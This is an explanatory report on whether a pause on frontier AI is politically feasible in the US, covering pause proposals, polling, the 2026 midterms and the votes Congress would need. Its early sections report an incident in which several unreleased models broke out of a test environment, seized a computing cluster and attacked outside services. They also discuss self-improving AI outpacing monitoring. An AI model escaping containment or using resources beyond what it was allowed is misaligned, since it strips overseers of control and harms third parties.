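# Whether a pause on frontier AI is politically possible, and whether to back one developer to win the race instead

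## What a pause would be, and what makes one politically possible

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. A pause would halt the development of more capable frontier AI, either for a fixed time or until developers or regulators meet stated conditions. Researchers and executives signed a public call for a pause in 2023. In 2026, members of the US Congress proposed bills to halt or ban parts of the work, and some heads of the companies asked for a slower pace.

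Many people who fear advanced AI doubt that anyone will stop it, and some of them plan instead to help the developer they trust most stay ahead of the others. Whether that plan makes sense depends partly on whether a pause is possible. "Pause" covers a range of measures, some much harder to bring about than others.

### The fear behind the proposals

The main fear is loss of control, meaning that people could no longer correct or stop an AI system. *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, by Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, describes an incident in July 2026 in which several unreleased OpenAI models together broke out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fist and Khan expect such incidents to do more harm if models improve faster than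 companies' ability to monitor them. Some people also fear human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, has put the chance that AI will "wipe us out" at 10 to 20 percent, a remark quoted in the findings of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a bill that U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026.

Much of the worry concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science,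 compares the process to a family line. People ask an AI to create a better child, then ask that child for its own child, and after a few generations the descendants may be very unlike the first AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that if systems fully build their own successors, much more depends on how well people can secure and monitor them.

People disagree about how near this is. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, commissioned the study and, Salvaggio reports, redacted the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders can do little to check the figure. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*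 summarizes the debate, including the opposing argument, made by the writer Ramez Naam in September, that AI still automates only short stretches of research and that, with diminishing returns, each gain in capability should produce a smaller speedup. Zittrain thinks anyone with a firm timetable is deluded or selling something. Supporters of a halt can accept that and still want one, because rules and inspectors take time to put in place and nobody knows how much time there is.

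### Six measures under one name

A fixed-term halt to large training runs, the computing jobs that produce models, is the oldest of the current proposals. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted a public, verifiable halt that included every key actor, and a government moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than 1,000 people signed, among them Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No such halt followed. Musk went on to head xAI, a frontier developer, and by December 2025 he was saying that he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez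 Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. A fixed term tells everyone the earliest date on which work may resume, but that date may arrive before the safety work is done.

A conditional halt ends when a condition is met rather than on a set date. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026, contains one. If Congress passed it, developers would have to stop work on advanced AI until a new federal agency was running and had set up safety rules and a process for reviewing models, according to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. After that, companies would submit plans before development and seek approval before deployment. The halt would therefore end once the rules and review process were in place, even if no one had shown that the systems were safe.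 An administration could shorten the pause by quickly writing weak rules, or prolong it by taking its time.

Unlike a pause, a ban forbids a particular kind of system, or a way of building one, and lets other development continue. In October 2025 Hinton, Bengio and a number of technology leaders signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities generally. They left it to governments to impose the prohibition, which could be lifted once there was both broad scientific consensus that the work could proceed "safely and controllably" and strong public support. Within a year the demand had reached Congress. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. His version is stricter than the 2025 statement's because it would be permanent.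 Individuals who broke it could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

The reach of a ban depends on how it defines superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Most people in the field call a system that matches human performance artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and use "superintelligence" for something beyond it. Axios noted that on the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra that its president, Greg Brockman, said might qualify as AGI. If he was right, the ban would cover a product already on sale. The bill would also forbid what it calls precursor characteristics. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed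 by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the capacity to deceive humans, to help design weapons of mass destruction or to modify the system's own functions. Critics worry that bans would also block beneficial uses. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to one treaty proposal, argues that the systems that could design a deadly virus might also design a vaccine against it. Casar says his bill leaves most AI alone, including medical uses.

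A ban on recursive self-improvement would stop developers from using AI to build its successors, whatever the resulting system could do. The columnist Ezra Klein called for one in *The New York Times* on 20 September 2026, and the economist Tyler Cowen replied two days later on his blog, *Marginal Revolution*, in "Banning self-recursive improvement in AI models?" Shapira (2026), who hosts a podcast on AI risk, lists both pieces. Casar told reporters that his bill was aimed at recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Within a week, Representative Ro Khanna was preparing a bill to ban it temporarily, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026). The Sanders–Casar prohibitions, by contrast, would not expire.

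A ban on using AI to develop AI would have to define which uses count, which is hard. *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an essay in Hyperdimensional by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes two kinds of recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is an input to making more of itself, as when smiths used iron to make iron or programmers use software to write software. In strong recursion, the technology plans and carries out the development of its successor alone. The writer would support laws against handing AI companies over to AI, but sees almost no evidence that this is happening. The writer opposes a ban on weak recursion, partly because developers also use AI to monitor other AI and to do safety research. OpenAI has an obvious stake in the answer, but the distinction is useful to supporters of a ban too. On this account, a ban on strong recursion would interrupt very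 little today, while a ban on weak recursion would stop work that AI laboratories do every day. If a bill doesn't specify which kind it bans, a regulator or a court will have to decide.

Pacing means limiting how fast frontier AI advances without stopping it. In 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to help develop the tools for it. Fist and Khan propose that the government first identify which kinds of automated AI research carry severe risks and set thresholds for them. It would then give companies incentives to move staff and computing power into safety research, defenses against misuse and the wider application of existing models. Only research past the thresholds would have to slow. The limits would have no end date because they would loosen as safety work made further automation less dangerous. Fist and Khan want preparations to begin now, but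 pacing itself only if it proves necessary. They leave open whether a threshold would measure the speed of the research or the capability it is aimed at.

A moratorium on data centers would limit the supply of computing power. Under the U.S. Senate bill of March 2026, nobody could build or upgrade a data center used for AI at scale, or one above 20 megawatts with the dense racks or liquid cooling typical of AI work. The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws on matters including the review of AI products before release, the sharing of AI's economic gains, electricity bills, local consent and union jobs, and one of those laws expressly ended the moratorium. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas and inspect sites. American companies could not export AI chips to countries without comparable laws. But existing data centers could go on training models, so frontier development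 could continue for some time, and most of the conditions for ending the moratorium have little to do with loss of control. Fist and Khan object that it would hold back useful applications along with risky research.

Any of the six could be unilateral, meaning one company or country adopts it whatever the others do, or coordinated, meaning each party keeps to it only if the others do.

### What "feasible" runs together

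Someone who calls a pause infeasible may mean any of four things. People may not want it. Those with the power to enact it may lack the political will, meaning the readiness to adopt a measure and accept its drawbacks. The companies or states it binds may not comply. Or nobody may be able to check whether they comply, which is the problem of verification. These are easily blended. *Yes, fear of self-improving AI might actually lead to a slowdown*, from Faster, Please!, lists polarization in Washington, the economic rewards of AI and competition with China together as doubts. Polarization is an obstacle to passing a law, while competition with China bears both on passing a law and on whether a signed agreement would hold.

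The Sanders–Casar bill could be popular and still be blocked. Even if three in four American voters supported it, it would need a majority in both chambers of Congress and the president's signature, or two thirds of each chamber to override his veto. The Los Angeles Times report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave it long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, and President Donald Trump had told the United Nations the day before, as Common Dreams recorded, that "We will only encourage superintelligence." Defeat under this president and Congress would not show that a pause is impossible. It would also leave open whether OpenAI would obey the law and whether inspectors could catch a company that did not. Supporters could respond to a veto by seeking more votes in Congress or a different president, but better inspection technology would not by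 itself overcome it.

The questions do affect one another, because doubt about what other countries would do has become a reason not to legislate at home. Casar said that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement, according to Roll Call. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group that rejects the idea of a pause, goes further. It argues that governments would not trust one another enough to stop, that each would have a strong incentive to defect, and that nobody could force a powerful state to comply even if inspectors could detect every violation. On this view, the plan fails on commitment, which is a harder problem than verification. This is a serious argument against a worldwide moratorium, but it is much weaker against a law that binds companies within one country, where courts and police already exist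 to enforce it.

A government can also halt an AI model without a new law, so a hostile Congress does not rule out every kind of halt. In June 2026 the US government banned Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, though Congress had passed no such ban. Shapira, in *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, thought the government's reasoning foolish but welcomed the ban as a precedent showing that a government can pause AI. The ban shows less than that. It applied to one model from one company under US jurisdiction, and by early September Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1, which *AI 185 preference cascade*, a weekly review of AI news, rated very good.

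### Seeking a pause or backing a developer

People who fear advanced AI can put their effort into either of two competing responses. One is to seek a pause, by campaigning, legislating or negotiating for any of the stronger measures above. The other is to back the developer they judge most careful, by working for it, giving to it or lobbying for it, so that it stays ahead of its rivals. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, expressed this idea in the title of a piece of 29 September 2026, "You can't do safety from second place", which Shapira lists. Supporters of this approach hope the leading company can use its lead, the time a rival would need to reach its present capability, for safety work while the others catch up. Some add that a careful company at the frontier raises standards across the industry, which Anthropic calls a race to the top.

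People often arrive at the second response through fatalism, the belief that no effort could bring about a pause. A single refusal can stop a particular measure, but fatalism is justified only if every measure worth having faces a lasting obstacle. Political judgments can also change quickly. In the week Sanders and Casar announced their ban, *AI 185 preference cascade* described it as suddenly "not so crazy" to think that such a thing might pass.

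A person can hold both positions, and some organizations do. Fist and Khan include a longer American lead among their preparations for pacing, arguing that it would give the country more time to manage the risks. A reader commented beneath the article that extending a lead presumably means continuing to accelerate the work that pacing is supposed to restrain. Fist and Khan mean a national lead, but the same difficulty applies to one company's. Anthropic also combines the two positions. In June 2026 it wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and Scientific American called the warning politically fraught because the company was a front-runner in the race it wanted to slow.

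The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2026), drew the opposite conclusion from the same fear, though he does not want to slow self-improvement. He argued that if Anthropic means what it says, whichever laboratory has the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else should have access to it. Howard was wrong to claim that the frontier would then stand still by definition, because a rival could use the model to build a better one, and the rule would then bind the rival instead. His proposal is still far from the position of those who back a preferred developer, since he would restrain the leader first and they want the leader to keep going.

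## What voters want and how much they care

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, and already did three years before the incidents of 2026. In August 2023 the polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,001 people for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, and found that 72 percent of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8 percent wanted to speed it up. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* contrasted this result with OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's view that Americans would be foolish to slow his company's progress.

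Later polls have found similar majorities. In a Pew Research Center survey of adults from 17 to 23 February, 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly, 19 percent said the pace was about right, 2 percent said it was too slow and 16 percent were unsure (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). A YouGov (2026) poll for The Economist from 9 to 11 May found that 71 percent thought the pace was too fast and 2 percent too slow. In a survey of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, 64 percent said too fast and 8 percent too slow (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). The pollsters worded their questions differently, so the lower figure in September does not show that opinion had changed since May.

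Some of these answers may have little to do with frontier models. When Fox News asked registered voters about the "use" of AI early in 2026, 60 percent thought it was happening too fast and 6 percent too slowly. Someone who resents a chatbot on a customer service line could say "too fast" without having an opinion on whether OpenAI should train a larger model.

Most voters in both parties say AI is advancing too quickly, though the gap between the parties may have widened. In a YouGov poll that ended on 1 June, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans said so. In the AP-NORC poll in September, the figures were 76 and 54 percent. Two pollsters can get different results for many reasons, but President Trump had by then argued publicly against slowing down, and some Republicans may have followed him. Voters don't clearly trust either party more on AI. Labow reports that 23 percent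 trusted the Democrats more, 21 percent the Republicans, and 39 percent neither.

### Slower, at what cost?

Poll questions about the pace of AI are more informative when they include a trade-off, because respondents give up nothing by saying that AI moves too fast. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that in September 2025 Gallup found 80 percent of adults wanted the government to keep its rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant slower progress. The result is strong, but the question combines two subjects, so a person who mainly fears identity theft would say yes as readily as one who fears loss of control. The trade-off is also mild, since most respondents say they want slower progress anyway. *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (The Daily Beast, 2025) reports a similar result from the May 2025 Axios Harris poll, in which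 77 percent wanted companies to get AI right even if progress slowed, and 23 percent preferred speed despite the risk of mistakes.

Most Americans polled still choose caution when the alternative is staying ahead of other countries. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters chose a careful approach that manages the risks over rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos put a similar choice to 1,277 adults in a four-day online poll that ended on 20 September 2026. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73 percent thought it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23 percent chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. In the same poll, 73 percent worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society.

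These majorities don't show that people would accept falling behind China. A voter can choose "careful" while assuming that the United States will stay ahead. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) suggests that many do assume this, or at least want both caution and a lead. CBS and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, the same week as Reuters and Ipsos. Most said the United States must develop AI faster than China, but most also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted AI to slow down, and very few wanted it stopped completely. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that in the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Competition therefore matters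 less to the public than control does, but enough people care about it that opponents of a pause can appeal to it.

Support also falls when people can decline to choose. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 percent said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13 percent said it would be a bad thing. The rest, about a third, were unsure or gave no answer. Campaigns for and against a pause would compete for that third, and for the many people who only weakly support slowing down.

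### Asking about a pause by name

The Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter, surveyed 2,000 adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025 for *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Just under two thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until safety is proven, and nearly three quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. The survey also asked about "superhuman AI", defined as systems that significantly exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Thirty percent said nobody should ever develop it, and 64 percent either took that view or wanted development only after someone had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe.

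The institute campaigns on this issue, so its survey wording deserves a close look. Respondents first read a description of superhuman AI that fairly mentioned both enormous benefits and extreme risks. But it also said that many researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks, an idea few people would have had in mind unprompted. The phrase "until safety is proven" made the pause sound temporary and prudent, and the option itself mentioned no downside, such as delayed medicines or a Chinese lead.

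Some respondents also seem to have agreed with whatever they read. They could support more than one approach. Among people who work in AI or machine learning, 52 percent supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both. People who knew least about what AI can already do show the same pattern. An immediate pause was their second most popular approach, but 39 percent supported unrestricted development. The pause also ranked higher among women, people without a college degree and people with household incomes under $50,000 than among men, graduates and people with higher incomes, who preferred to regulate AI as governments regulate medicines or software.

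Together, the CBS result and the survey show that support for restricting AI depends heavily on the question asked. Very few Americans want to stop AI, about three in ten would forbid superhuman AI forever, and nearly two thirds would pause advanced AI until someone proves it safe. Those positions are compatible, but a politician who relied on the last figure to defend a permanent ban would overestimate support by about a factor of two. Because the conditional pause is more popular, a bill limited to it would start with an advantage over the Sanders–Casar bill's permanent prohibitions.

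Many of these people don't expect to get what they want. In the same survey, 67 percent thought superhuman AI would be developed, and 23 percent thought government action or technical obstacles would prevent it.

### The breach and the resignation

In 2026, a July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models and a resignation from Anthropic in September brought the subject to people who had not been following it. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic. He said the two companies were more focused on beating each other than on acting responsibly, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). By the next day his post had more than 115 million views. He had left two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop*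 (2026), so he gave up money by leaving and had no stake in the company's share price.

The breach was the more serious event, but the resignation may have reached more people. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026) covered the escaped models in August and again on 1 September, but its 15 September issue credited Coxon with bringing AI risk to public attention. A story about a named person who gives up money because he fears for humanity is easier to tell than one about a fault in a test environment. Other insiders then spoke up, including Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist, who put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent. By 20 September, 69 percent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown.

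It is harder to show that the events changed anyone's mind. Reuters and Ipsos have asked since March whether AI is having a negative impact on society. In September 39 percent said yes, the highest share so far, up from 36 percent in August. The September poll had a margin of error of three points, so the rise could be chance. The August poll also came after the Hugging Face breach, so we can learn almost nothing about the breach's effect from the comparison, though we can learn something about the resignation's. Polls on the pace of AI development show no jump either, though YouGov in May and AP-NORC in September asked different questions.

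The summer's events most likely gave people a reason to think about an opinion they already held. That could still matter a great deal in politics, because lawmakers can safely ignore a view that voters hold but never think about.

### How much it counted in November

Polls seem at first to conflict on the salience of AI, the term political scientists use for the weight voters give an issue. In NBC's exit poll of the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial factor (23 percent) or a major factor (33 percent) in their vote for Congress. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports these figures for data centers alone. Yet in October, fewer than 1 percent of voters in a New York Times/Siena poll named AI and data centers as the most important issue in their vote, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian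 think tank. Gallup found that they ranked tenth of eleven issues, ahead of only climate change.

Both results can be true because the pollsters asked different questions. NBC let voters rate AI separately, so a voter could call the cost of living, corruption, immigration and AI all major factors. Siena asked for the single most important issue. A voter who puts AI fifth out of five major concerns counts toward the 56 percent but not toward Siena's figure. Cato notes that AI came last against other issues in several of NBC's own exit polls. The ranking is probably the better guide to whether a pause is politically possible, because a politician who must choose between a voter's first concern and fifth will usually choose the first.

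But an issue that few people rank first can still decide a close race if it sways some voters and the candidates differ on it. The 23 percent who called AI and data centers crucial are too many to dismiss, even if some of them were only agreeing with an interviewer. Cato reports similar combined figures for states with very different politics from New York or California. In Ohio, 55 percent of voters called AI and data centers crucial or major, as did 57 percent in Texas and 53 percent in Mississippi. Between 55 and 58 percent in those states also said AI would hurt society.

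The exit poll also combined AI and data centers in one item, so a farmer worried about groundwater and a programmer worried about extinction would have given the same answer.

### Data centers on the ballot

Some voters also decided directly whether to restrict data centers. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites a count by Ballotpedia and CNBC of 41 local measures to restrict them, in 10 states. Restrictions won in 40 and lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of industrial projects. Other trackers counted differently, and some results came in late.

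The score is less decisive than it looks. Twenty-one of the 41 measures were in Ohio, so the result partly reflects opinion in one state. Such measures also tend to appear where residents have already organized against a project, and those places are unlikely to be typical. The measures ranged from outright bans and moratoriums to limits on energy use, voter-approval requirements and nonbinding votes. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) includes a Kansas measure against a type of battery storage in its count.

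Still, the opposition is broad. In an August poll of 1,000 adults reported in Talking Points Memo, 65 percent opposed data centers in their own communities, including 52 percent of Republicans. In NBC's exit poll, local opposition was 76 percent.

Whether this amounts to support for a pause on frontier AI depends on why people object. The same researchers asked respondents to explain their views in their own words. Twenty-eight percent mentioned environmental harm, often water use, 15 percent mentioned noise and other damage to their quality of life, and 10 percent mentioned utility bills. Only 13 percent expressed distrust of AI or the industry, and some of them wanted better regulation before wide deployment, which is a much weaker demand than asking companies to stop training models. A developer that found a quiet site, brought its own power and used no local water could satisfy most of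 the objections and keep building larger models.

The wording matters here too, because pollsters asked about a data center in the respondent's community. People oppose many things near their homes that they accept elsewhere, such as prisons and airports. A company that loses a vote in one Ohio town can build in another state, in which case the vote has moved a data center without slowing AI.

Some evidence, however, links opposition to data centers with views of AI itself. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed a local data center, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. People may mention water because it is the respectable local objection, when a general dislike of AI matters more to them. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro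 and Frazin that data centers represent a fear of losing jobs to AI as well as rising energy prices. He has an interest in that interpretation, but the CBS result fits it. Even so, fear of losing one's job is a different motive from fear of losing control of AI, and it would lead people to support different laws.

### What the money bought

Two rival networks of political action committees, which raise money to influence elections, focus solely on AI policy. Leading the Future, whose backers include venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, wants light federal regulation and opposes state AI laws. Public First, founded by former members of Congress Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, wants stricter rules. Its funders include Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to a syndicated report in NDTV Profit, Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates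 it backed won; Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still uncalled.

On those numbers the opponents of regulation did better, with a win rate of about 85 percent against 59 percent. But Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. A group that funds 40 incumbents who each have a 95 percent chance of winning without its money should expect 38 winners even if the money achieves nothing. A group that supports challengers in close primaries might win half its races and have changed the result in several. To judge either network, one would need to know how its candidates would have done without its support, which a win rate doesn't show.

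The winning candidates that Leading the Future backed were not always its allies. The group spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican governor-elect of Florida, who came out in favor of state AI regulations that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Donations in safe seats may still be useful to the industry, since access to lawmakers helps a donor who only wants to block a bill. The group sometimes lost when it took a real risk. It spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, whose defeat was one of the year's biggest surprises.

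Leading the Future's best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Bores lost a Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan in June, after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. The result is weak evidence that supporting AI regulation makes a politician more likely to lose, although some people took it as a warning. The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same law and supported a moratorium on data centers, according to a report carried by Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws. Voters could therefore choose between two supporters of AI regulation, and they chose the one with less outside money behind him. Bores had also polled in single digits before the attacks made him famous, according to Encode AI's general counsel.

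The victory also hurt Leading the Future's fundraising. After an outcry from OpenAI's employees, the company's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. In October, Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

Public First did not campaign for a pause, and NDTV Profit describes both networks as promoters of AI that draw largely on tech money. The successful candidates Public First backed include Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote state AI laws in California and Colorado, and Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whose bill concerns evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks. Their elections make regulation more likely but provide little evidence about whether voters would accept a pause.

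### How fast politicians moved

People who think a pause is possible can fairly reply that politicians acted although voters did not rank AI first. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said in 2025 that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing new permits for data centers. Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general and a candidate for the Senate, also changed his position. Both lost, Abbott to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium on construction. Democrats, many of whom had campaigned against data centers, won both chambers of Congress. The day after the election, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri became the highest-ranking Republican to support a national moratorium on data centers, according to The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (2026).

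These changes have come so quickly that the politics of 2025 are weak evidence that a pause will never have support. A year before the election, few would have predicted that the governor of Texas would stop approving data centers. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than the industry's money on this issue.

Politicians who change position quickly can also fail to follow through. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, found that Texas was still issuing some permits after Abbott's announcement, and Hinojosa said his halt was "in name only". Her own party may soften its position too, since new governors will want the jobs and tax revenue. The politicians who changed position did so on data centers, where angry residents could point to a building site and a bill. Voters can't see a training run in the same way, so supporters of a pause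 would have to find another way to make frontier AI visible to them.

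## Whether the United States could enact a pause

A federal pause would start as a bill in a House or Senate committee, where most bills die. If the committee approved it and the chamber's leaders scheduled a vote, the House could pass it by a simple majority. In the Senate, a minority can block a bill by keeping debate open, a tactic known as the filibuster, and ending debate normally takes 60 of the 100 members. The president could then sign or veto the bill. To override a veto, Congress needs two thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes.

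The U.S. Senate sent Sanders's data-center moratorium bill to its Commerce Committee on the day he introduced it in March 2026, and the committee had not acted on it by late August. LegisLetter's *S. 4214* (2026), a page that tracks the bill, listed no cosponsors. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the plan with Sanders in March but introduced the House version only on 24 June, with nine cosponsors, all Democrats.

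Committees should be friendlier to a moratorium from January 2027, when Democrats take over both chambers and choose the chairs. The House moratorium bill went first to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, would normally become chair, and he has called for a national moratorium, according to a Washington Examiner article reproduced in VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley*. But bills that Congress hasn't passed by January lapse, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

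### Counting to 60, 67 and 290

In December 2026, Rob Wiblin counted the votes a pause would need in the new Congress. He wants the AI race slowed, and he hosts a podcast at 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit that is deeply worried about AI. He puts the Democrats at 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. If every Democrat voted for a pause, they would need four Republican senators to end debate. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives.

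WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, gives a slightly different count, with 55 Democratic senators, 256 Democratic representatives, and one Senate seat and ten House seats unassigned. On those numbers, the Democrats would need five Republican senators to end debate, and 12 senators and 34 representatives to override a veto. The Senate counts probably differ because Wiblin treats Mississippi as a Democratic gain, while NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported it as still uncalled. Neither count is certified, but on both, an override would require about a quarter of Republican senators and a fifth of Republican representatives to defy a president of their own party.

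Not all Democrats would vote for it either, and each one who votes no would have to be replaced by another Republican. When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced the data-center bill, Senator John Fetterman of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, replied that "A moratorium is China First", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders, AOC Introduce Bill to Pause Data Center Growth* (2026). Senator Tim Kaine of Virginia, another Democrat, was more ambivalent in an interview for Lightman's *Data center battles started in the states. Now it’s at Congress*. He said that some communities may have too many data centers, but others would like the local taxes from one.

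Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate. He points to three Republican senators who have led the push for action, Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn, and guesses that many more are quietly sympathetic. Sixty votes are plausible for a bill on testing or reporting, but supporting some AI law is very different from supporting a pause. A Senate majority could also lower the threshold to a bare majority by abolishing the filibuster, but Trump could still veto the bill.

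Until President Trump's term ends in January 2029, a federal pause needs either his signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers, which doesn't exist today. Under a sympathetic successor, the same bill would need only a House majority and 60 senators. Possible candidates for 2028 have begun to compete on the subject. The Los Angeles Times reported that Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI the day before Sanders and Casar unveiled their ban. But some people expect dangerous systems in 2027, before a president elected in November 2028 could sign a pause.

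### How far the bills fall short

Hawley's moratorium is the furthest from a pause on frontier AI. He called for it on 11 November in a post on X that also asked Republicans to defund Planned Parenthood and suspend the gas tax (quoted in full in Townhall's *Republican Senator Josh Hawley Has Called for a Nationwide Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). His spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that it would last until Congress guaranteed that electricity rates would not rise. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal already sponsor a bill meant to do something close to that, the GRID Act, which would require data centers to have their own power source, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). If Congress passed it, Hawley's reason for the moratorium would largely disappear and companies could keep building data centers.

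The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill has broader conditions, but it too would restrict only buildings and chips. Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* explains that this may not be enough, because companies can also improve models by finding more efficient algorithms, which takes no extra computing power. Systems could therefore become dangerous before a shortage of data centers held companies back. A moratorium would still slow companies that rely on ever larger training runs, but nobody can say when the slowdown would start.

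The FRONTIER Act addresses developers directly and has the best chance of passing of the bills discussed here. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the work on the bill, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July with five cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), frontier developers would have to manage catastrophic risks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents, and their duties would depend on their size. The government would license private organizations to do the checking and could revoke the licenses of those that did it poorly.

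A company that met those duties could train a model of any size. The bill includes a power to intervene when a model poses a catastrophic risk, as Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* reports, and that could stop a particular system. But Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, asked for more tools to make companies fix problems early "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Intervening that late would give safety researchers little time to work in advance.

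Even this bill has moved slowly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that it was waiting for a hearing in September, when Obernolte hoped for a House hearing in November and a vote on a combined AI package in December. Two other proposals with support in both parties also stop well short of a pause. Hawley and Blumenthal want a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems, and Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran want to require a "kill switch" that lets a person shut a system down.

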